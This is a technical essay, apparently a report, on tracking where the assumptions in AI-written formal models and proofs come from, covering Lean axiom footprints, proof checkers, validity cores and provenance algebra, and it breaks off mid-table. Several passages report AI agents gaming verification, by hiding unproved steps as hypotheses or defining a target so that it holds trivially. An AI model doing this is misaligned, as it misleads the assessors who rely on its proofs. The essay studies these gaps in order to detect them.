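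AI now has a hand in most new papers in some fields. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, analysed about 1.2 million biomedical papers using 379 words that language models favour. From earlier trends, they expected 33% of abstracts in December 2025 to contain the word "these", but 50% did. Let $p$ be the expected share and $q$ the observed one. Even if every AI-assisted abstract contained the word, the share of assisted abstracts would have to be at least

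$$\frac{q-p}{1-p}=\frac{0.50-0.33}{1-0.33}\approx 25\%.$$

Holzwarth and colleagues get a tighter bound by using many words together, and they treat this bound as their estimate. It was 89% for full papers in December 2025. For random 255-word passages, it was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections, where a number like M1 would normally appear. The estimates assume that people's own vocabulary would have kept to its earlier trend. That assumption becomes less certain each year, as people pick up or deliberately avoid the words that language models favour.

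*More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) gives a similar estimate of 87% for the first half of 2026 (range 77% to 95%). Almost all the astronomers who declared using AI said they used it for grammar, clarity or language editing. High rates of AI-assisted writing therefore do not show that AI chose the papers' numbers.

Invented references are better evidence that authors leave some AI-written content unchecked. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*LLM hallucinations in the wild*, 2026) searched bibliographic databases for the titles of 111 million references. Some real references always fail to match, so they counted only the increase in unmatched references over the rate before language models came into wide use. By August 2025, this excess was 0.27% of references in a sample of biomedical journal papers and 1.91% on SSRN, a preprint server for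 the social sciences. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained almost 147,000 invented references in 2025.

Other studies also find a low but rising rate of fabricated references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarizes a study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who found them in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. Detection errors matter a great deal at such low rates. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, the corrected audit of 50 survey papers, lowered its figure from 17% to about 0.14%.

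Review did not remove most of these references. Zhao and colleagues traced the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still in them. The references were spread thinly over many papers, so an assessor could not solve the problem by blacklisting a few. If a paper states M1 without a reference, a program that checks references has nothing to look up.

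"Cited literature" is therefore a weaker origin class than it sounds. A citation shows that someone published the assumption, but not that a person chose it or anyone measured it. Rejecting every paper with signs of AI writing would exclude most recent biomedical research, usually because of its grammar. DisMech's `quote_role` field already separates a paper's own results from background, but a record should also show whether the paper measured a value or only assumed it. M1's paper only assumed the opening time, and a record that included this would show an assessor that the measurement is missing. A publication date before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 makes an AI origin unlikely, though it does not make the value correct.

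### Synthetic data

Synthetic data come from a program, not observations. Suppose an engineer simulates 10,000 emergency shutdowns and, following M1, has the program draw each valve opening time from between 2 and 3 seconds. The results are saved in a file called `valve_times`. A year later, a colleague finds the file among the plant's measurements, sees that no opening took longer than 3 seconds, and records M1 as confirmed by 10,000 observations. But the program took its limit from M1, so the data would have agreed with M1 even if the AI had written 30 seconds.

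Medical researchers have made a comparable mistake with data of unknown origin. *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets, on stroke and diabetes, from Kaggle, a website where anyone can upload data. Neither dataset came with information about when, where, why or how it was collected. QUT (2026), the lead researchers' university, reports that the datasets met none of nine criteria for data provenance. Gibson and colleagues found 125 studies that had nevertheless used them to build models for predicting disease. Three of the models showed evidence of use in clinical practice, and a medical device patent cited one.

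The researchers could not verify that either dataset was authentic, but this does not prove that a program generated the data. Still, Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports that the datasets contained thousands of duplicated patients and very few missing values, which is unusual for real medical records. Some papers supplied their own origin for the stroke data. Two attributed it to clinics in Bangladesh, another to health organizations including the WHO, and another to records from the consultancy McKinsey.

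When the researchers challenged one paper, which the journal later retracted, an author responded by citing 25 others that had used the same data. Eighty-six review articles have also cited the studies, and Adrian Barnett, one of the researchers, told Retraction Watch that "there's a kind of laundering effect there". Kaggle's spokesperson said that synthetic data are legitimate for benchmarking and development but not as primary evidence for medical decisions. That is reasonable, but users can follow it only if the data are labeled as synthetic.

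An accurate label also helps people avoid circular tests. *How far can you borrow?*, a study of copying gene annotations between species, compared the copied annotations only with ones that had experimental evidence codes. Otherwise, the test would partly have compared machine predictions with other machine predictions. An engineer could do the same with valve data by excluding any file that a simulation produced.

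### Effects left out of the model

If the AI leaves an effect out of the model, there is no entry for someone to correct, as there is for an assumption with a false origin. Suppose the chemicals in the reactor start to decompose above 90 °C and give off extra heat. L1 describes only the main reaction, and nobody wrote down that other reactions are negligible. The traceability matrix then has no row for decomposition, so there is no empty source cell for anyone to notice.

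*Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, the 2025 study with the aircraft-weight example, offers a little evidence about missing assumptions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet formalized 58 requirements for nine aerospace systems. The researchers compared the results with earlier formalizations by people and judged 46 to be logically equivalent. Two lacked an assumption that the people had included, such as the aircraft weighing more than zero. The study concludes that language models cannot extend a requirement beyond what the document states, but two cases and a model released in 2024 don't support so strong a conclusion. The newer models that Djaffal and colleagues tested mostly made the opposite mistake of adding things.

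Leaving out the aircraft's weight is also much less dangerous than leaving out decomposition. Let $R$ be the set of things the real system can do and $B$ the set of things the model allows. A proof that every behaviour in $B$ is safe applies to the real system if

$$R \subseteq B.$$

Without the assumption about weight, $B$ also includes aircraft with negative weight. The verifier may raise a false alarm about one of them, but it won't miss a real danger for that reason. If the model leaves out decomposition, $B$ lacks something the reactor can do, so the proof becomes easier and its conclusion may be false.

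One partial remedy is to require a scope statement that lists what the model covers and excludes. For example, it might state that the model covers heat from the main reaction and excludes decomposition and stirrer failure. Each exclusion then becomes an assumption with its own origin class, and an assessor can ask who decided on it and why.

A hazard checklist can prompt people to think of exclusions. In a hazard and operability study, a method from the chemical industry, a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to what each part of a plant is supposed to do.

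| Guide word | Question about the reactor | Where the model deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| No | What if the stirrer stops? | Nowhere |
| More | What if the feed arrives faster than planned? | H1 sets a maximum |
| Less | What if the valve opens only halfway? | Nowhere: M1 covers only the time |
| As well as | What if a second reaction gives off heat? | Nowhere |

For every "nowhere", the engineers have to extend the model or write down an exclusion. The method still depends on someone recognizing the hazard when the guide word comes up. An AI could fill in the whole table with "negligible", which would turn one unrecorded omission into several unsupported assumptions. That would still be an improvement, because someone could see the assumptions and check that they came from the AI.

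### Records that resist alteration

Software companies need to show customers that nobody tampered with a program after it left the developer. The tools they use for this can also protect provenance records, but each tool proves only something narrow.

| Defence | How it works | What a successful check proves |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash | A program calculates a short code from a file's exact contents | The file is identical to the one that produced the trusted hash |
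| Append-only log | Each entry's hash also depends on the previous hash | Nobody has changed, removed or reordered the entries covered by a hash that an outsider kept |
| Signed attestation | Someone uses a secret key to sign a statement about a file's hash | Someone with access to that key signed exactly that statement about exactly that file |
| Additive label | The software sets the origin once and stores approvals separately | If the log is intact, approval did not replace the origin first recorded |

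Changing "3 seconds" to "5 seconds" or to "3 s" in M1's record would give it a completely different hash, although only the first edit changes the assumption. A hash therefore identifies a particular file, not the assumption in it, and can't show that two differently worded records have a common origin.

In a simple append-only log, if $r_i$ is the $i$-th record, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two pieces of data, then

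$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i).$$

If someone changed M1's origin from "AI" to "human", that entry's hash and every later one would change. Whoever runs the log could recalculate them all, so someone outside needs to keep a copy of a recent hash. Even that copy would not help detect an entry that was false from the start or an event that nobody recorded.

In-toto, an open framework for securing software production, uses signed statements to check a sequence of steps. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record with the hashes of the files that went in and came out. For the reactor, the steps could be the AI's draft, an engineer's review and the verifier's proof. If someone swapped in a different model after the review, the hashes would no longer match. But unless the signed statement had to include the test results,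 the engineer's signature would look the same whether the engineer had timed the valve or approved the model without reading it.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how hard it is to forge the record of how a program was built. At the first of its three main build levels, a record exists. At the second, a hosted service produces and signs it. At the third, the service also keeps the signing key out of the build's reach. An AI that drafts formal models should work at the third level, so that it cannot sign a false account of its own work. Measuring instruments could sign their data in the same way. The simulated `valve_times` file would then lack the instrument's signature, although a genuine signature would not show that the instrument was accurate.

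With additive labels, M1's history might look like this:

1. The AI writes M1. Origin class: AI generation. Source: none.
2. An engineer approves M1. Test performed: none.
3. A technician times the valve 50 times under operating conditions. Longest time: 2.7 seconds.

The approval adds a name but leaves the origin as it was. The technician's measurements validate M1, but it remains machine-supplied.

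If an engineer read "3 seconds" on a screen and typed it into a new model, the new record would have a valid hash, a genuine signature and a place in an intact log, but it would list the engineer as the author. Biologists could trace the misspelling "Putaitve" from record to record because few people would make that mistake independently. A matching value of 3 seconds would be weaker evidence of copying, since many people might choose it for a valve.

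## Finding which assumptions a proof depends on

Knowing that an AI made up M1 matters only to people who rely on something M1 supports. In the reactor example, a person could find what M1 supports by reading two short proofs. AI systems now write proofs that run to thousands or millions of lines, so software has to find the dependencies instead. Proof assistants such as Lean can list the assumptions that one proof used, and some model checkers can look for a smaller set that would have been enough. When there are several ways to prove the same thing, neither list is complete, but older methods from AI and database research can find what is missing.

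### How Lean computes an axiom footprint

In Lean, an axiom is a statement that someone declares to be true without proving it. Suppose the engineers declare the reactor's six assumptions as axioms and prove safety by jacket cooling. In simplified form, part of their file might look like this:

```
axiom M1 : openingTime ≤ 3

theorem jacket_safe : ∀ t, temperature t < 95 := ...

#print axioms jacket_safe
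-- D1, L1, H1, M1, propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound
```

The `#print axioms` command produces the list on the last line, which is the theorem's axiom footprint. According to the *Axioms* chapter of Lean's manual, the list includes axioms that the theorem uses only indirectly, through other theorems.

Lean finds these axioms by searching the stored proof. It looks up every definition, theorem and axiom that the theorem mentions, then everything that those mention, and so on. Let $U(x)$ be the set of things that $x$ mentions, and let $A(x)$ be $\{x\}$ if $x$ is an axiom and empty otherwise. The footprint of $x$ is then

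$$F(x) = A(x) \cup \bigcup_{y \in U(x)} F(y).$$

The search needs to visit each item only once, so it is practical even for long proofs. *Can you prove that a proof doesn't use a specific axiom?* (2026) explains that the search takes place outside Lean's logic. No theorem in Lean can state that another theorem avoids M1, so a claim about a footprint is only as reliable as the program that computed the footprint. Rute (2025) argued on Lean's discussion forum that a serious checker should not depend on `#print axioms`, because the command is part of the user interface and could have bugs.

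Three entries in the reactor's list are standard Lean axioms for ordinary mathematics. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, as when they count 1/2 and 2/4 as one number. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty collection. Most proofs use these axioms. In the build for *Less Is Harder Than More* (2026), 154 of the 175 declarations scanned depended on all three.

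Any other name in the list needs an explanation. M1 is listed because the proof assumes it. Another possible entry is `sorryAx`, an axiom that can prove any statement. Lean uses it when a proof contains `sorry`, the placeholder users write for something they have not yet proved. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the editor will still mark a theorem as proved if the placeholder is in another theorem it relies on, but `#print axioms` will reveal it. The `sorryAx` entry does not show which statements lack proofs or how many there are. A named axiom like M1 is much more informative because a reader can look up exactly what it assumes and who supplied it.

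A footprint describes one proof of a theorem, so it can include assumptions the theorem doesn't need. If the AI's jacket-cooling proof had used M3 unnecessarily, M3 would still be in its footprint. Footprints can also change when nobody has edited the proof. *The Footprint Moved*, from the small independent website Artificial Wasteland, gives the example of a one-line theorem about even numbers. Its footprint contains two of the three standard axioms under Lean 4.35.0 but all three under 4.36.0, because Lean's automatic search finds a different proof of one small step. That change is harmless, but in a reactor model the same kind of search could replace a step based on plant data with one based on an AI's guess.

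Engineers can prevent an update from adding an axiom unnoticed by writing the proof's expected list of axioms into the file. Lean's `#guard_msgs` command compares this list with the actual one and reports an error if they differ.

### Axioms and explicit hypotheses

The AI could make M1 a hypothesis, a condition in the statement of the theorem, instead of declaring it as an axiom. The theorem would then begin "if the valve opens within 3 seconds". Its footprint would no longer include M1, although the proof would still depend on it.

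| How the AI writes M1 | Simplified Lean | Where a reader can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom | `axiom M1 : openingTime ≤ 3` | In the footprint |
| Hypothesis | `theorem jacket_safe (m1 : openingTime ≤ 3) : ...` | In the theorem's statement |
| Definition | `def openingTime := 3` | In the definition |

With a hypothesis, the engineers could apply the same theorem to another reactor by proving the hypothesis for that reactor's valve, while an axiom applies everywhere in the model. An axiom is easier to trace, because every later proof that uses the theorem automatically inherits the axiom. Anyone who uses a theorem with a hypothesis must either prove the hypothesis or repeat it in their own statement, so it should never disappear, but readers can easily miss it in a long statement.

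*Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* (2026) uses both kinds of check. It deals with stag hunts, games in which everyone does well if all players cooperate but a player who cooperates alone does badly. It proves that if players commit through a verified mechanism, promising to cooperate is never worse for a player than the alternative. The project used `#guard_msgs` to fix the footprints of all 56 declarations, and none contains anything beyond Lean's standard axioms.

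The result still depends on a substantial assumption about the world, namely that an outside service reports the players' intentions truthfully. The paper puts this assumption into a typeclass, a named bundle of requirements that anyone applying the theorem must meet. This makes the assumption easy to find, but only for someone who reads the theorem's statement as well as its footprint. The paper also includes one example that meets the requirements and one that does not, which shows that the requirements can be met and that they rule something out, but not that any real service is truthful. *Lean-Verified Handshake*, which covers closely related work, proposes the mechanism as a possible verifier component for guaranteed safe AI, but only sketches how secure hardware might provide the truthful reports.

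Conditional theorems can also make unfinished work look finished. In 2026, AI agents formalized a long proof from quantum complexity theory, producing 126,367 lines of Lean. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that only one explicit placeholder remained on 29 April, although 114 of the 283 target declarations were still incomplete. In some cases, an agent that could not construct an object had assumed that it existed, leaving the missing step to whoever used the theorem next.

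When the project restored the intended statements, the number of placeholders rose from one to ten, because gaps hidden in hypotheses became visible again. The agents later filled them all. The project also added automatic scanners, including one that flags hypotheses that merely repeat the theorem's conclusion. Another scanner looks for names associated with unproved assumptions. Its final version flagged 63 declarations in a snapshot from 6 May and none by 11 May.

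### Comparator and SafeVerify

An assessor who receives a proof from an AI needs to know whether it proves the agreed statement and uses only the agreed axioms. Comparator, a tool originally developed by the organization that maintains Lean, checks both. The assessor writes a "challenge" file that states the theorem and leaves a placeholder for the proof. The AI supplies a "solution" file with the same theorem and its proof. A settings file names the theorem and lists the permitted axioms.

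Comparator works in four steps:

1. It builds each file in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the file's code can do, and exports the result in a simple format.
2. It checks that everything the challenge's statement refers to is the same in both files.
3. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
4. It runs the exported solution through Lean's kernel again. A second, independently written kernel can repeat this step.

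For the reactor, the assessor could permit the three standard axioms plus D1, L1 and H1. Comparator would then reject the jacket-cooling proof because of M1 and the quench proof because of M2. The list of permitted axioms contains only names, so the assessor should also check that the H1 in the solution is the engineer's maximum feed rate and not a different assumption with the same name. This check is easiest if the axioms are in a file that the AI cannot edit.

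A challenge can also leave a definition for the solver to fill in, such as the number of seconds a valve may take. Comparator checks the definition's type and axioms but cannot determine whether its content is suitable. According to its documentation, a person or another program must always check such definitions separately.

SafeVerify does a similar job by comparing two compiled files. For each theorem in the assessor's file, it looks for a theorem in the submission with the same name and statement. Definitions must also have the same content, unless the assessor's version contains a placeholder. By default it permits only the three standard axioms, but users can change the list. It can also save its findings, including each declaration's axioms, as structured data, which would make it easier to fill in a traceability matrix. Unlike Comparator, it leaves sandboxing to the user, and it does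 not recheck imported files unless someone modifies it.

Both tools also guard against deliberate attempts to mislead the checker, although Breitner (*Riemann con leche*, 2026) reports seeing no AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being asked.

### An audit of 635 AI proofs

In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu inspected the footprints of 635 proofs released by the developers of AI theorem provers, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover-72B. All the proofs solve problems from miniF2F, a benchmark of mathematics competition problems written in Lean.

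None of the proofs contained a placeholder or an invented axiom. Eleven of Kimina's proofs used `native_decide`, which settles a calculation by running compiled code. They therefore relied on Lean's compiler, a much larger program than the kernel, and failed the strictest version of the audit. The other 624 passed. A third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, had no proofs to audit, because its miniF2F release contains only the problem statements, with placeholders where the proofs should be.

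The problem statements did less well. An automatic comparison of the Lean and English versions flagged 15.2% of the problems in one DeepSeek set as mismatched. The comparison measures text similarity, which is only a rough guide to whether the meanings match. Its overall rate was within 1.2 percentage points of a rate experts found in earlier work, but it may have flagged different problems.

The audit shows that these provers did not need to invent axioms to solve competition problems. This is weak evidence about AI-written world models, where a proof may depend on physical facts that mathematics alone cannot establish, such as a valve opening within 3 seconds. In those cases, inventing an assumption may be the only way to finish the proof.

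### What a clean footprint misses

If the AI writes `def openingTime := 3`, the 3 seconds become part of the model's definition of opening time. Lean can then prove, without any axiom or hypothesis, that the valve opens within 3 seconds. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that a real valve opens that quickly. Lu and colleagues found the same problem in pure mathematics. The original paper claimed that two expressions were equal, but an early draft by the agents defined one expression as the other. This made the equality trivially true, and the agents later had to restore the original definition and find a real proof.

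A project with no axioms of its own may therefore still need a careful review of its definitions. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) identifies ten definitions that reviewers have to trust. Other projects have far more to read. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem of algebra. The definitions behind the theorem's statement are in around 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully.

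Even with good definitions, a theorem may not mean what its users think. For example, a theorem about a reactor's temperature might cover only whole seconds and miss a spike in between.

Such gaps are common in published work. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its AI-written mathematics results. For about 38 of these, according to Xena Project, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw a paper alongside a clean footprint could easily assume so. Mickus and Petkevičius (2026), in *ProofVMM*, found a similar gap in a campaign to discover faster ways of multiplying large numbers. Five of its ten missions had the status "Proved", but two of the five had established only special cases. In a separate session, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 21 theorems that Lean accepted but made no progress on the target theorem.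 LeanTrail, a system described in *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026), therefore reports separately whether a theorem has a complete proof and whether its statement matches the paper.

Contradictory assumptions are harder to notice, because they make proofs easier. Suppose the reactor model includes both M1 and a statement that every valve in the plant takes at least 5 seconds to open. No valve can satisfy both. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean could prove both that the temperature stays below 95 °C and that it reaches 500 °C. Pechersky and Rute (2022) discuss a tiny example, a theorem with an empty footprint whose hypothesis is that 1 equals 2 and whose conclusion is that 3 equals 4.

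Axioms would at least appear in the list, but Lean cannot check whether they contradict each other. An AI can try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions, but if it fails, there may still be one. A better test is to describe one situation in which every assumption holds, as the stag-hunt paper does with its example. For the reactor, this could be one complete shutdown with a definite valve time, feed rate and water temperature. Such an example would prove that the assumptions are compatible, though not that they are true.

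These problems also affect carefully built collections. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, an audit of five widely used Lean benchmarks, produced 4,833 findings. Software could confirm 398 of them, including unsound axioms, and theorems that were true only because their conditions were impossible to satisfy.

### Finding a smaller set with a model checker

A reactor changes over time, so engineers might prefer to model it as a set of states and rules for moving between them. A model checker returns a counterexample when such a model violates a property, but when it proves the property, it may return only "valid". *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties* (Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen, 2016) presents a way to find which parts of the model the proof needed.

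The input has three parts. $I$ describes the possible initial states, $T$ describes the permitted steps from one state to the next, and $P$ is a safety property, such as "the temperature is below 95 °C". The simplest kind of proof shows that the property holds at the start and that no step can break it:

$$I(s) \Rightarrow P(s), \qquad P(s) \wedge T(s,s') \Rightarrow P(s').$$

This is often not enough. For example, if the reactor is at 94 °C and the valve is still closed, the next step could take it over the limit. A model checker then looks for additional facts, called invariants, such as "while the valve is closed, the temperature is below 80 °C". It may also check several steps at once.

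Ghassabani and colleagues treat $T$ as a list of separate rules, $T_1 \wedge \dots \wedge T_n$. An inductive validity core is any subset of these rules from which $P$ still follows, and it is minimal if removing any rule from it would break the proof. In the terms used for the reactor, each core is a support set without the initial conditions, which the method always keeps. An assumption about the starting temperature would therefore not appear in the core even if the proof depended on it.

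Their example is a small program that combines an input with its previous output, takes the absolute value, and adds it to a running total. The total can never be negative, however the program combines the two numbers, so the core leaves out the rule for combining them. A simpler method that traces which variables feed into which would keep that rule, because the combined number affects the total.

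The most obvious way to find a minimal core is to remove one rule, try to prove the property again, restore the rule if the proof fails, and repeat for every other rule. This takes a new proof attempt for each rule, and some attempts may never finish. The faster algorithm starts from the proof that the model checker has already found:

1. It finds the smallest number of consecutive steps that the proof has to consider.
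2. It discards invariants that the proof does not need.
3. It discards rules that the remaining proof does not need.

For the last two jobs, the algorithm uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and numerical constraints can all hold together. The solver checks whether the rules and invariants could hold while the property fails. It finds that they could not, and returns a small group of the constraints that cannot all hold together. The proof doesn't need anything outside that group.

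Ghassabani and colleagues tested the method on 476 models with valid properties. With Z3, the fastest of the four solvers they tried, it added an average of 17% to the time to find the proof. Removing rules one at a time failed to finish within an hour for 19 models. The fast method does not guarantee a minimal result. Its cores were about 21% larger on average than minimal ones, and the worst was more than eight times as large. Running the fast method first and then removing rules one at a time from its output gives a minimal core if it finishes, but this takes about 32 times the original proof time on average.

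Most of these models had only 6 to 40 equations, and the model checker handled only linear arithmetic. The rate of a chemical reaction usually rises exponentially with temperature, so engineers would have to replace L1 with linear bounds before using such a tool. Those bounds would be new assumptions with their own origins.

A core can also expose a badly built model. If the core for the reactor's temperature limit left out the heat-release law, something would be wrong, because proving that a reactor stays cool should require knowing how much heat it produces. The contradictory valve times would produce such a core, since those two assumptions alone can prove anything.

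### Why one core is not enough

A property can have more than one minimal core. Ghassabani and colleagues give a simple example with two statements, $a$ and $b$, that are both true at the start. One rule keeps $a$ true, and another keeps $b$ true. The property is "$a$ or $b$". Either rule is enough to prove it, so each is a minimal core by itself.

Similarly, for the reactor, a model checker might return the jacket-cooling core, {D1, L1, H1, M1}, and an assessor could conclude that safety depends on M1. It might instead return the quench core, {L1, H1, M2}, and M1 would then seem irrelevant. Both conclusions are wrong, because the property needs M1 only if the quench proof is unavailable. Lean's footprints have the same limitation, since a theorem has one stored proof and therefore one footprint.

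To see how often this happens, Ghassabani and colleagues computed up to 13 cores for each model using different solvers and methods. They compared the cores using the Jaccard distance, which is zero for identical sets and one for sets with nothing in common:

$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The reactor's two cores share two assumptions out of five, so their distance is 0.6. In the experiment, the average distance was 0.026 but the maximum was 0.878, so a few models had very different cores. The true variety could be greater because the researchers did not search for every core. They suspected that multiple cores sometimes reflect backup systems in the design and sometimes redundant requirements. The reactor has two cores because of its emergency quench, which exists so that safety does not depend on the jacket alone.

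### Keeping track of every support set

AI researchers faced this problem in the 1980s while building programs that reasoned from uncertain assumptions. If an assumption turned out to be wrong, the program had to determine which of its conclusions were still supported. Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986) describes a truth maintenance system that records every known set of assumptions that supports each conclusion, so it can do this immediately.

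De Kleer calls a set of assumptions an environment. He calls the collection of environments that support a statement its label. An assumption's label contains one environment, which holds only that assumption. When a rule derives a new statement from earlier ones, the system merges one environment from each earlier statement's label, repeating this for every combination. It then deletes any environment that contains another environment in the same label, because the smaller one is enough to support the statement.

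The reactor proofs need three intermediate statements:

| Statement | Label |
|---|---|
| The reaction produces heat no faster than a known rate | {L1, H1} |
| The jacket starts removing heat soon enough and fast enough | {D1, M1} |
| The quench water can absorb enough heat | {M2} |
| The temperature stays below 95 °C | {D1, L1, H1, M1}, {L1, H1, M2} |

The last row follows from two rules, one that combines the heat limit with the jacket and one that combines the heat limit with the quench. If somebody later wrote a longer jacket proof that also used M3, the system would add the environment {D1, L1, H1, M1, M3} and then delete it, because {D1, L1, H1, M1} is enough without M3.

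The system also keeps a list of "nogoods", which are sets of assumptions that lead to a contradiction, and removes any environment that contains one. If a survey found quench water at 30 °C and the engineers accepted the measurement, M2 would become a nogood by itself, and the label for safety would contain only the jacket set. This gives some protection against proofs that work only because their assumptions conflict, but the system can't exclude a contradiction that no one has derived yet.

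### The reactor's polynomial

Database researchers later did the same bookkeeping with algebra. Someone who queries a database may want to know which stored facts produced an answer. In *Provenance Semirings* (2007), Todd Green, Grigoris Karvounarakis and Val Tannen attach a symbol to each fact and calculate with the symbols as the query runs. They multiply the symbols when an answer needs two facts together and add them when there are two alternative ways to reach it.

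A semiring is a set in which addition and multiplication follow the usual rules, but subtraction and division need not exist. Here, 0 stands for something with no derivation and 1 for something that needs no assumptions. For the reactor, let $h$ stand for the limit on heat production, $j$ for the jacket's cooling and $q$ for the quench:

$$h = L1 \cdot H1, \qquad j = D1 \cdot M1, \qquad q = M2.$$

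Safety follows from $h$ and $j$ together, or from $h$ and $q$ together, so its polynomial is

$$h \cdot j + h \cdot q = D1 \cdot L1 \cdot H1 \cdot M1 + L1 \cdot H1 \cdot M2.$$

Each term is one of the two support sets. M3 is in neither set, so an assessor who cares only about the temperature limit can ignore M3.

Withdrawing an assumption means replacing its symbol with 0. If the engineers withdraw M1, the first term disappears and the quench proof still stands:

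$$D1 \cdot L1 \cdot H1 \cdot 0 + L1 \cdot H1 \cdot M2 = L1 \cdot H1 \cdot M2.$$

| Withdrawn | What remains |
|---|---|
| M1 | L1 · H1 · M2 |
| M2 | D1 · L1 · H1 · M1 |
| M3 | Both terms |
| L1 or H1 | 0 |
| M1 and M2 | 0 |

A result of 0 means that no known proof is left, not that the reactor is unsafe.

Replacing a symbol with 1 means accepting that assumption without further question. If the assessor accepts D1, L1 and H1, the polynomial becomes $M1 + M2$. The safety conclusion then depends on the AI having been right about either the valve or the water, so validating either assumption would give a proof that contains nothing unvalidated from the AI.

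The algebra can keep more detail than de Kleer's labels. If a proof used L1 in two steps, its term would contain $L1^2$, and if two different proofs used the same assumptions, their term would have the coefficient 2. The algebra would also keep the unnecessary term with M3 from the longer jacket proof. To find minimal support sets, an assessor can apply the rule $a + a \cdot b = a$ and ignore powers and coefficients, which gives the same result as de Kleer's method. The extra detail is useful for other questions, such as how many proofs use M1.

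Green and colleagues proved that substituting values into the polynomial gives the same result as rerunning the query with those values, so the polynomial only has to be computed once. The values can be costs, access permissions or, with more care, probabilities. The original method covers only queries without negation, so it does not apply directly to a step such as "no other valve is open, therefore...".

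Two terms in the polynomial are not always independent reasons to believe a conclusion. M1 and M2 came from the same AI, perhaps in the same response, and whatever made it guess wrongly about the valve could also have made it guess wrongly about the water. They appear in the polynomial as unrelated symbols, so only their provenance records would show the connection.

### From mathematics to large world models

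Listing the axioms a proof depends on works well even at very large scale. *Binary Belief Propagation Fixed Points* (2026) describes a project that checks 6,709 declarations every time it builds, and the build fails if any of them uses a nonstandard axiom. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis released in November 2026 has 17 million lines, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that the proof's five headline theorems depend on only the three standard axioms.

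Such an audit is simple in mathematics because nearly everyone accepts the same three axioms, and only a proof that goes beyond them needs further attention. A world model also needs empirical assumptions, since logic alone cannot give the heat-transfer coefficient of a particular vessel. The reactor model has six, and a realistic plant model could have hundreds, each about a different pump, material or operating rule. Mathematicians have studied the standard axioms for generations, whereas a single AI may have written M1 a minute before using it. Unfamiliar names in the footprint would be a warning sign in a mathematical proof, but they are normal in a world model, so the list is useful only when each name leads to a provenance record.

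Finding every support set is much harder than finding one, because alternatives multiply. Suppose a safety argument has 20 stages, with two ways to prove each stage from different assumptions. Multiplying everything out gives $2^{20}$ combinations, or 1,048,576 support sets, from only 40 assumptions. Software can avoid most of this by leaving the expression in factored form. For the reactor, that is

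$$L1 \cdot H1 \cdot (D1 \cdot M1 + M2),$$

and the 20-stage argument needs only 40 symbols. Substituting 0 for a withdrawn assumption works just as well in this form, so engineers can find out whether any known proof survives without listing all the support sets. The factored form also makes it obvious that both reactor proofs depend on L1 and H1.

The polynomial includes only proofs that somebody has found. To look for another, the assessor could leave M1 and M2 off Comparator's list of permitted axioms and ask an AI to prove the temperature limit again. If it succeeds, the new proof becomes a third term. If it fails, a proof might still exist. But if someone can describe a situation in which D1, L1, H1 and M3 all hold and the reactor overheats, no proof from those four assumptions can be valid. In this reactor, that happens if the coolant valve sticks shut and the quench water arrives hot.

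## Weighting assumptions by their origin

A list of the assumptions behind a proof does not show how likely each one is to be wrong. The jacket-cooling proof depends on D1, L1, H1 and M1, and most assessors would trust the plant data behind D1 more than the AI's guess about the valve. Weighting expresses this difference as a number or grade for each assumption, so the assessor can work out how far to trust the conclusion. But weights help only if they reflect how often each kind of assumption is wrong. Most of the evidence we found on this comes from biology, where large databases mix claims from experiments, curators and software.

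### How INDRA scores a claim

INDRA (the Integrated Network and Dynamical Reasoning Assembler) is software that assembles causal models, mainly of how proteins in a cell affect one another. It takes claims from curated databases and from machine readers, programs that extract claims from the text of papers. INDRA converts each claim, such as "MEK1 phosphorylates ERK2", into a standard format called a Statement, and merges duplicates. Each Statement keeps a list of its mentions. A mention is one database entry or one sentence from which a machine reader extracted the claim, and it includes an identifier for the paper.

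Bachman, Gyori and Sorger (2023), in *Automated assembly of molecular mechanisms at scale from text mining*, used six readers on about 570,000 papers. Together with the databases, these gave about 900,000 different Statements, 63% of which had only one mention. INDRA therefore needed a way to estimate how far to trust a claim from one sentence, and how much a second or third sentence should add. For a Statement with $k$ mentions from one reader, its formula is

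$$P(\text{error}) = e_{syst} + (1 - e_{syst})\,e_{rand}^{\,k}.$$

The formula allows for two ways of going wrong. With probability $e_{syst}$, the reader misunderstands this claim systematically, so every mention is wrong. Otherwise, each mention is wrong with probability $e_{rand}$, independently of the others, and the Statement is wrong only if all $k$ mentions are. With $e_{syst} = 0.05$ and $e_{rand} = 0.3$, the results are:

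| Mentions | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.335 |
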